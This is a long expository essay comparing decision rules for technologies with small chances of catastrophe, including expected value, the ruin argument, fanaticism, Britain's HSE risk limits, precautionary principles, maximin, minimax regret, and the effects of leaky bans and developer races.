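William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, rejected two of Weitzman's assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The first is that avoiding zero consumption has unlimited value. If society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, the usual utility formula would justify paying however small the chance of a collision, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks near-zero consumption is extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

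He also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He uses Antarctic ice cores to derive an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He then finds that, across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods. Larger falls became rare quickly enough that the sum stays finite unless risk aversion is at least about 4. This evidence is more useful for wars and depressions than for a global collapse, because each of those countries could still trade with a functioning outside world.

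Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcome, its size gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Someone who wants to ban a technology because of an extreme outcome therefore has to show that a ban would make the outcome less likely.

Millner (2013) argues in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. Under the standard damage formulas, people would still have something to consume even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption, the usual utility formula gives an infinite loss when risk aversion is 1 or more, whether or not the tail is fat. Millner therefore rejects the formula and proposes one in which even zero consumption is a finite loss, so sufficiently unlikely outcomes can no longer change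 which policy is best.

The worse an extreme outcome is, the less likely it must be before it stops deciding the calculation. The loss of 1,000,000 in the invented example is finite, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of it still decides the result. Millner also shows that finite losses for individuals can add up to an infinite loss for society, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

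### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for prohibition without estimating probabilities at all. Their concern is ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species dying out. Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. Someone who runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year has a chance of

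0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

of surviving 1,000 years, and less than 0.01% of surviving 10,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

If the yearly risk of ruin stays the same forever, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. But if the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls steadily, halving every century, the chance of never being ruined is about 87%. A risk that people take only once does not build up either. Taleb and colleagues answer that accepting a one-off risk that seems reasonable makes the next one seem reasonable too. That is a good reason to limit the total risk from new technologies, but it does not show that every technology with some risk of ruin is unacceptable.

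They also argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Taken literally, this would forbid everything, because no choice has exactly zero risk of ruin. They avoid that result by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But someone still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and multiplying by infinity doesn't help with that decision. The Earth's survival is also weak evidence, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave about colliders.

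### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops but judge small-scale nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Engineers have studied reactor accidents extensively, and the damage from one would be far from global. If nuclear power grew so much that its dangers were no longer local, Taleb and colleagues would apply the stricter rule to it too.

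Modified crops, by contrast, can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can remove the new genes from the wild population. Farmers also plant these crops so widely that a hidden flaw could affect the food supply everywhere at once. In 2014, for example, almost 90% of US corn was genetically modified. Critics of modified crops argue that a harmful variety produced by traditional breeding usually dies out locally before it spreads.

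Weitzman had reached the opposite view of these crops five years earlier. He thought them much less worrying than climate change because countless combinations of genes have already arisen through evolution, and only the fittest have survived. A plant designed for traits that people like should therefore compete poorly in the wild. Taleb and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that moving a gene from a fish to a tomato skips the long process of selection. They disagree about whether engineered changes resemble those already tested by natural selection, a question for biologists that the mathematics of ruin cannot answer.

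The case against the crops also lacks a mechanism by which a gene that spread through cross-breeding would ruin humanity. The physicists who worried about strangelets could at least describe how one would consume the Earth. The danger of planting a single variety everywhere is easier to understand, but it applies to conventional crops too, as Taleb and colleagues partly accept.

The nuclear half of the contrast also has a weakness. *Ruin is forever* (2014), a sympathetic article from Resilience, questions whether the damaged reactors at Fukushima count as small-scale, because their effects were worldwide, though small in most places. If small worldwide effects do not amount to a risk of ruin, neither does the mere spread of a gene. A better reason to treat the two technologies differently is that plants, unlike radioactive material, reproduce.

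### Tiny chances of enormous gain

Expected-value reasoning that can forbid a technology because of a tiny chance of a vast loss can also require it because of a tiny chance of a vast gain. Suppose the technology in our example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a gain of 1,000,000, perhaps by making everyone healthy and rich for good. The expected value of building it rises from −989 to about +11. If the chance is 2 in 1,000, which nobody could reliably distinguish from 1 in 1,000, the expected value is about +1,011.

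Prohibiting a technology also carries a small risk of disaster. In the example, a world without the technology has a value of 0, but such a world might be unable to stop an asteroid or a plague. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster, valued at −1,000,000, the expected value of prohibition is −1,000, slightly worse than the −989 for building the technology. Weitzman himself asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and noted that some remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, have fat tails too.

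Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is even better. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that almost certainly kills you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. Drinking it gives an average of 1,000 years of life, so anyone who maximizes expected years of life should drink it.

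Most people would refuse to give up a certain prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but it is hard to find a consistent rule that justifies refusing. Imagine starting with a certain prize and receiving a series of offers. Each offer lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize a thousand times better. Every trade looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is about 2 in a billion. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three flaws. It is reckless and favours the final gamble, it is timid and at some point rejects an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

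Bounded utility, the kind of formula that Millner recommends and that caps the value of wealth in some of Jones's growth models, is timid. Near the limit, making a disaster a thousand times worse hardly changes the calculation. People also have to choose the limit, and their choice may decide the verdict. In the invented example, capping losses below about 10,800 makes building the better option, while a higher cap rules it out. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a stranger problem with avoiding fanaticism, which is that today's choices can depend on events in ancient Egypt. If the total value of history has a limit, the importance of one more happy life depends on how much happiness there has already been.

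The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes another response, which is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This would let society ignore the potion and the asteroid that costs $10 trillion to deflect. But a developer could divide a dangerous program into small parts. If the threshold is one in a million, 10,000 experiments that each carry a risk of one in ten million would all fall below it, although their combined risk is about one in a thousand. The threshold would have to apply to the whole program, and people would then argue about what counts as part of it. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that arguments against long-shot efforts to protect the future also tend to undermine the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors.

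People can also accept fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against it can't be defended in their fully general form. Accepting it keeps the arithmetic consistent, but in practice it gives great influence over the decision to anyone who can imagine a large enough outcome. A critic can answer a speculative disaster with an equally speculative benefit, and no evidence could decide between them.

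None of this justifies dismissing a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. People routinely insure themselves against smaller risks, and a probability threshold that excluded it would also exclude much of ordinary safety regulation. Fanaticism becomes a serious problem at probabilities such as 1 in 10^20, which nobody has any basis for estimating.

### Several catastrophes at once

A society usually faces several possible extreme outcomes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it cannot decide whether to avert each one separately, even if it knows every probability and cost.

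In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and later. With a risk aversion of 2, it would be willing to give up 40% to avert one of them. Averting either one therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the best plan is to avert only one.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total well-being |
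|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Well-being in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so numbers closer to zero are better. Once society has averted one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 33% of remaining consumption, less than its cost of 35%. This is because people who have already paid for one project feel the cost of another more, and because their future is no longer poor enough to make extra consumption so valuable. If there had been only one catastrophe from the start, averting it would also have been worth 33%.

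Dealing with the worst danger first and then moving down the list does not always produce the best plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society can avert only one, it should avert the first, but the best plan overall is to avert the other two and leave the first.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They stress that their numbers are rough. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate change is added because in their figures it is unlikely but very damaging, and greater risk aversion gives more weight to the largest losses. The formulas work only if the catastrophes are not too fat-tailed, so the model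 excludes the situation that worried Weitzman.

A prohibition is a project of this kind if the benefits it gives up are large compared with the whole economy. The ordinary test still works for a few bans that give up little. The same reasoning applies to what Martin and Pindyck call bonanzas, such as basic research that might make everyone much richer. The combined benefit of several transformative technologies is therefore not simply the sum of their separate benefits either.

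Extinction can happen only once, unlike catastrophes that can recur, so other extinction risks can reduce the value of banning a dangerous technology rather than increase it. Suppose two technologies each have an independent 50% chance of wiping out humanity. Banning one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. If the other danger is already gone, the same ban raises it from 50% to 100%. The ban therefore adds twice as much to the chance of survival in a society that has already dealt with the other danger.

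## Fixed risk limits and precautionary rules

One alternative to maximizing expected value is to set a fixed limit on risk. Under Compton's limit, a risk above three in a million would have stopped the bomb regardless of its benefits. Safety regulators apply similar limits to ordinary industry.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first drew up its limits for nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the resulting framework to workplace hazards in general.

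The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity in the "unacceptable" region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the "tolerable" region, people live with a risk in return for something they want, such as jobs or electricity, and operators must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the "broadly acceptable" region are so small that HSE does not usually ask for more safeguards.

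| Who is at risk | Unacceptable | Broadly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | Above 1 in 1,000 per year | Below 1 in a million per year |
| One member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per year | Below 1 in a million per year |

The figures are yearly chances of death. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, and regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000. It based this limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

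"As low as reasonably practicable" means that operators must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is a cost-benefit test weighted toward safety. In the invented example, cutting the danger from 10% to 5% was worth up to 45 units on expected value. HSE's test would require an operator to make the same cut even if it cost somewhat more than 45. Costs and benefits therefore still matter below the upper limit and stop counting only above it.

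HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Construction is one of the more dangerous industries, but it killed only about 1 in 21,000 of its workers in 1999/2000. Public concern about a hazard often decides whether it is acceptable well before the limit does. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The limit is therefore roughly the highest risk that British society already tolerated, which is a weak argument that anyone should tolerate it.

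Outright bans are rare. HSE's examples are 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer that is very hard to contain, and certain lead glazes for pottery. Safer alternatives existed, and the regulators judged that controlling these substances would take disproportionate effort. Even these bans rest partly on a comparison of costs, and a ban would be harder to justify that way for a technology that has no substitute.

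### When everyone shares the same risk

Suppose a technology exposes all eight billion people to the highest risk that HSE would tolerate for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 per year. If the deaths are independent, about 800,000 people die every year and humanity survives. If the risk is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone dies together, each person is in the same danger, but there is about a 1% chance of extinction within a century. A limit on individual risk is the same in both cases. It also permits a huge expected death toll in both, because it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. Even a "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million per year amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year when it applies to the whole world.

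The criterion for large accidents does take account of numbers. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam, so stretching it to cover human extinction goes far beyond its purpose. Someone who did so anyway, in the way that Kent stretched the British rule for radioactive waste, might hold the expected number of deaths constant. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year is an expected 0.01 deaths per year. For eight billion deaths, the matching probability is

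0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 800 billion per year.

Kent's limit was about a thousand times stricter because he started from a different rule. Existing regulations therefore do not provide a ready-made limit for global catastrophes. A yearly limit, like the monthly ceilings proposed for AI, suits a state risk, which builds up over time, but a limit on a step risk has to cover the whole event.

HSE recognizes that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood", for society to accept the hazard, but it gives no number for these. Many people who want to act on this worry appeal to the precautionary principle.

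### Damage, evidence and remedy

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two famous versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, goes further, calling for precautionary measures even if cause and effect are not fully established scientifically and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

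The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that precautionary rules share three parts: a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be) and a remedy (what to do if both conditions hold). Changing just one part can greatly affect the verdict.

| Damage | Evidence | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Credible evidence | Monitor it for signs of harm | Managed development |
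| Catastrophe | Credible evidence | Build nothing until tests show it is safe | Conditional moratorium |
| Catastrophe | Credible evidence | Never build it | Prohibition |
| Catastrophe | Nobody can rule it out | Never build it | Prohibition of almost everything |
| Any harm to health | Credible evidence | Never build it | Prohibition of most medicines |

The threat and the evidence are the same in the first three rows. An advocate who shows that a catastrophe is credible has established the first two parts of the rule, but still needs a separate argument for choosing a ban rather than monitoring or a moratorium. Appeals to "the" precautionary principle, as if there were only one, tend to obscure the need for that argument.

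The evidence condition is just as important. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, cite a useful classification from the debate over genetically modified crops. Probabilistic risks are supported by both theory and observations. Hypothetical risks follow from accepted theory, but nobody has the observations needed to estimate a probability, as with the worry that antibiotic-resistance genes might pass from crops to gut bacteria. Speculative risks have neither theory nor observations to support them. The killer strangelet is probably a hypothetical risk, since physicists could describe how it would grow but had never seen one. Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility, though they agree much less about what makes a possibility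 realistic.

People can also apply precaution before choosing a remedy. Toxicologists often take the dose that seems harmless to animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. They do this because wrongly restricting a harmless chemical usually does less damage than wrongly approving a poison, not because they believe people are exactly 100 times more sensitive. Critics reply that giving more weight to bad news distorts beliefs in the long run. That is a good reason to treat such a margin as a rule for acting and keep it out of the estimate of risk.

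Who bears the burden of proof affects how much evidence is gathered. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that a company has a reason not to look for harm if it may sell a product until someone proves it harmful, but a reason to investigate if it must show the product is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, safety need not be proved with certainty, only to some agreed standard. For a technology that might kill everyone, the dispute is then about how high that standard should be.

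### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong precautionary principles, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends two narrow ones.

Under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, regulators should pay extra to keep their options open when they do not know how likely or how large an irreversible loss would be. This extra payment is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, so it can justify a moratorium only when people can learn more. The principle also applies to the costs of precaution, since money spent preventing a harm often cannot be recovered.

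Sunstein recommends several increasingly cautious ways to deal with catastrophic harm. Regulators should at least count the full expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, because people tend to ignore small probabilities altogether. They should include secondary effects, such as panic and economic collapse, which often go uncounted. They may also add a margin for risk aversion. Where nobody can assign a probability, they may sometimes plan for the worst case, after considering what that would cost and what new dangers it would create.

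Most of this is calculating expected value carefully. The exception is planning for the worst case, which is a different kind of rule. Careful calculation can still change a close verdict. In the invented example, building would lose its advantage if secondary effects made the catastrophe one-eighth worse.

### Choosing the best worst case

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. This requires ranking the outcomes but not knowing their probabilities. Applied to every decision, the rule would be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and one worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would pick the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

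The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions, adapting a suggestion by John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

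Gardiner's everyday example of the restricted rule is buying insurance. He thinks the rule also fits climate change, and that most of the disagreement there is about whether its conditions hold.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that people lack precise probabilities and should decide as if the unknown ones were unfavorable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner's first condition bases his rule on the lack of precise probabilities, so the rule would stop applying to a technology if better estimates became available.

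Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires little sacrifice and certainly prevents a possible catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it. That doesn't help with harder cases, where the precaution requires a large sacrifice and might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule.

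The invented example shows how demanding the conditions of Gardiner's rule are. The loss of 800 is unacceptable and, by assumption, realistic. But there is an estimate of the danger, and people would care about a gain of 100. To apply the rule, someone would have to argue that the 10% is a guess and that life without the technology is already good enough. In the case of superintelligence, people who hope for a cure for aging will strongly dispute the second claim.

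### Regret, and decisions without probabilities

Minimax regret also requires no probabilities, but it takes missed benefits into account. The regret of an option is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Sven Ove Hansson compares the two rules using the example of a dying lake, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Treating the lake with iron acetate would harm animals that drink from it, a loss of 5. The lake's death would be a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake would be saved by the treatment, would recover without it, or would die either way.

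| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, and minimax regret recommends the treatment. The maxim "better safe than sorry" does not settle which rule is the precautionary one. Hansson thinks it is maximin, because the treatment could make the worst case worse. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of the precautionary principle, since it gives some weight to what people forgo.

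Beyleveld and Brownsword propose a rule for what they call extreme uncertainty, when regulators can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Under their rule, prevention is rational if the harm would be worse than giving up the activity unnecessarily. In a simple choice between building and not building, this is the same as minimax regret, because the regret from an unnecessary ban is the lost gain and the regret from a mistaken launch is the harm. The rule also gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation that sets the probability of harm at 50%. In the invented example, that calculation gives 50 − 400 = −350, so all three methods reject building.

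The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that precautionary principles are redundant because of a similar match, in which Gardiner's rule leads to the same choices as expected value with equal probabilities. Defenders reply that the 50% is made up and creates an "illusion of control". Leaving out a made-up number is more honest, but a rule that leads to the same action is no better informed. The rule makes sense only when people know nothing about the probability, which is rare. Physicists in 1999 could not solve the equations for strangelets, but they had good reasons to think the probability of a disaster was far below 50%.

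### Does precaution forbid the ban too?

Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid every option, and he argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms are therefore incoherent. If regulators must prevent every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they cannot approve a new drug, because it might harm patients, and they cannot ban it, because some patients might die without it. Manson made the same point about catastrophes. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a remedy, critics can justify rejecting the remedy just by imagining how it, too, could lead to catastrophe. People can overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

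Sunstein adds that weaker versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete proof before taking precautions. Steel calls the two criticisms together the dilemma objection, and finds the usual replies inadequate. One reply is to ignore threats for which the evidence falls below some minimum. This helps only if the evidence for the precaution's side effects also falls below that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection need not think about resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible harm just because the discussion began with a different one.

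Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing, from the precautions that pass this test, the one with the smallest downsides. "Nobody may do anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe" cannot consistently justify a ban on a technology, because it also counts against the ban. But if advocates require a scientifically plausible mechanism for the catastrophe, and the technology has one while the ban does not, the principle supports the ban without contradicting itself. Steel applies the same test to preemptive war. If every version that would have justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq also counted against it, the precautionary principle could not justify the invasion.

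Efficiency then often favors something milder than prohibition. If a moratorium with a safe test would protect people just as well and burden them less, Steel's principle recommends the moratorium. The choice is harder when building and banning could both plausibly lead to catastrophe. A version of the principle applied to both threats forbids both options, so people have to compare how large and how likely the threats are, which is much of what the principle was supposed to avoid.

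Steel answers the charge of triviality by arguing that uncertainty has often served as an excuse for delay. Regulators were slow to act on asbestos, for example, because its link to lung disease was unproven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also examined supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation and others only mild measures, such as a warning label on products with saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators have tended to act too late against pollutants and hazardous products, but weaker evidence for banning whole technologies in advance, since prohibitions have different drawbacks from warning labels.

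### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves that precautionary rules conflict with basic conditions that any reasonable decision rule should satisfy. In the version of the argument that Boyer-Kassem (2017) examines in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, the precautionary rule requires only that, when two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, people prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to lead to one.

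Peterson combines this with three other conditions. The first two are that people can rank all the options consistently and that they do not prefer an option that never does better than another. The third, which he calls the Archimedean condition, is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for a worse mix of non-fatal outcomes. Most of the conflict comes from this third condition.

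A variant of the invented example shows why. Technology A has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of 800. Technology B has an 82% chance of the gain, a 9% chance of no effect and a 9% chance of the loss. Their expected values are

A: 90 − 80 = +10
B: 82 + 0 − 72 = +10.

In terms of expected value, A and B are equally good, because B's lower danger exactly balances its lower chance of success, as the Archimedean condition requires. But if a difference of one percentage point is enough, the precautionary rule requires preferring B, which is inconsistent with regarding the two as equally good.

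Peterson concludes that the precautionary rule should be abandoned. Boyer-Kassem would instead drop the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. Anyone who believes that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a catastrophe already rejects that condition. Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework requires a list of all possible outcomes, whereas precaution has mattered most when the harm was unexpected, as when chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer. A further objection is that Peterson's rule takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each option.

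Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that conflicts remain even if people cannot compare every pair of probabilities or values. In his first result, two technologies are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but one is more likely to bring a benefit. A rule based only on catastrophes must accept both, while a rule of choosing the better prospect, other things being equal, accepts only the one with the likelier benefit. This is a fair criticism of the first rule, but an advocate of precaution can avoid it by using benefits to break ties, as Stewart acknowledges they might. He replies to the point about surprises that a precautionary rule yields no recommendation without at least a rough description of the outcomes.

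These theorems show that a person who gives absolute priority to preventing catastrophe cannot also accept every trade-off between danger and benefit. They do not show that caution is irrational. HSE's upper limit also rules out such trade-offs, because no benefit justifies exceeding it except in unusual cases.

### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate. Under this principle, people should consider the losses a restriction would cause, including missed opportunities, and those who want the restriction bear the burden of proof. The principle also holds that regulators should judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, prioritize well-supported threats over speculative ones, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

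Much of this is good advice, and it corrects a real bias, because nobody can point to the patients an uninvented drug would have saved. The burden of proof is more questionable. Most products can be tried and then withdrawn if they cause damage, so requiring evidence of harm is reasonable. But if the first failure could make recovery impossible, that evidence arrives too late. Beyleveld and Brownsword report that in 2010 a US presidential commission on synthetic biology rejected the extremes on both sides. It recommended "prudent vigilance", which means assessing benefits and risks before and after projects begin. This form of managed development depends on being able to correct mistakes.

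The ethics writer Brian Tomasik defends expected value in *Why Maximize Expected Value?* He imagines a rescuer who can either save one of three kittens for certain or take an even chance of saving all three. The gamble saves 1.5 kittens on average. Under maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, the rescuer would save one for certain because the gamble might save none. But each kitten, not knowing which of the three it was, would want the rescuer to gamble, since that would raise its chance of survival from one in three to one in two.

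The argument is strong when all that matters is how many of the people at risk survive, because a rule that prefers the safer-looking plan then lowers everyone's chances. It is less decisive about extinction, which also prevents later generations from existing, though a supporter of expected value can count that loss too. Another common defense of expected value is that it gives the best average results over many decisions. This works for an insurer with thousands of customers, but a catastrophe that ends the series of decisions leaves no later successes to offset it, as in the argument from ruin.

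### Four rules and one technology

The hypothetical technology has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of a loss of 800. The table shows the results of applying expected value, maximin, minimax regret and an illustrative 1% risk limit. The middle column adds the option of waiting for a test that misses one danger in ten, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 1%.

| Rule | Build now | Wait for the imperfect test | Never build | Build now or never? | Best of all three |
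|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +10 | +73 | 0 | Build | Wait |
| Worst outcome (maximin) | −800 | −800 | 0 | Never build | Never build |
| Largest regret | 800 | 800 | 100 | Never build | Never build |
| Chance of catastrophe (1% limit) | 10% | 1% | 0% | Never build | Waiting is allowed |

If the only choice is between building now and never building, expected value alone favors building. That result is the same whether the 10% estimate comes from a thousand trials or one expert's guess, even though an estimate of 12% would favor not building.

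Maximin and minimax regret make the opposite mistake. They treat the 10% danger of building now the same as the 1% danger after the test, so they reject both. Maximin would still reject the technology if the danger were one in a billion and the gain a million. But it would recommend building if the world without the technology had any chance, however small, of a disaster worth −900.

Minimax regret takes account of the gain, but it can be too reckless, whereas maximin is too timid. If the gain were 900 instead of 100, minimax regret would recommend building even at a 99% chance of catastrophe, because a missed gain of 900 is worse than a loss of 800. Its recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the gain is 100 and the options are building now and never building. A second technology then becomes available, which is safe or dangerous in the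 same circumstances as the first but would gain 1,000 if safe and lose 2,000 if dangerous. The largest regret from never building rises to 1,000, while the largest regret from building the original technology rises only to 900, so the rule switches from never building to building the original technology.

The 1% limit depends on the probability of harm but not on the benefits. It forbids a technology with a 1.1% danger however much good it would do. On its own, it also permits one with a 0.9% danger and a gain of only 1, whose expected value is about −6. HSE avoids the second problem by requiring operators to justify and reduce risks below its limit. A limit for each technology does not account for the total risk from many, and a threshold for ignoring small probabilities has the same problem.

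With a perfect test, waiting would be acceptable under all four rules. It would have the highest expected value, no chance of catastrophe and a maximum regret of only 10, and it would tie with never building under maximin. The rules therefore conflict much less when people can safely find out whether the technology is dangerous.

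## Whether a prohibition would lower the risk

Every comparison so far has given "never build" a value of 0, which assumes that a ban stops everyone. Real bans stop only some developers, and if only the careful ones obey, the careless ones will build the technology instead. Someone who has shown that a technology is too dangerous therefore still has to estimate what would happen under a ban.

### A ban that leaks

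Suppose new evidence raises the danger in the invented example from 10% to 15%. Building is then worth 85 − 120 = −35, and a ban that everyone keeps is worth 0. But there is also a less careful rival. If the rival builds the technology, the danger is 20%, and the expected value for everyone is 80 − 160 = −80. If the rival ignores the ban with probability *q*, the ban is worth −80*q*. It is better than building as long as

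−80*q* > −35, or *q* < 44%.

Above 44%, a careful developer who wants the best outcome for everyone should build first, even though the technology will do more harm than good on average.

Enforcement can change this. If *q* is 60%, the ban is worth −48 and building is better. Inspections that cut *q* to 30% would raise the ban's value to −24, so the ban would be better than building if the inspections cost less than 11 units.

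The 44% figure assumes that everyone shares the gains and losses, that the careful developer can finish first, and that the rival gives up after losing. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to build regardless, and that the risks of the two versions are independent. If the careful developer builds too, the chance that both versions are safe is only 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Building is then worth 68 − 256 = −188, compared with −80 for keeping the ban. When finishing first does not stop the rival, the ban is better at every value of *q*.

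For a ban to be worse than building, the rival must also be more dangerous. If its version carried the same 15% danger, the ban would be worth −35*q*, which is never worse than building. The argument "If we don't build it, someone worse will" therefore depends on a claim about how the rival would behave, and that claim needs as much evidence as the claim that the technology is dangerous.

### When two rivals would both rather stop

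A rival's decision may depend on what it expects others to do, which a fixed *q* leaves out. Suppose two equally careful developers each decide whether to build. The winner now keeps the gain of 100 and the other loses 100, perhaps because it falls under the winner's power. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 800. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected value for one developer.

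| Danger | Neither builds | Only this developer builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +55 | −135 | −40 |
| 15% | 0 | −35 | −205 | −120 |

At 5%, each developer does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would prefer that neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, each prefers to make the same choice as the other, which is called a stag hunt. Both refraining and both building are then equilibria, meaning that neither developer wants to change its choice alone.

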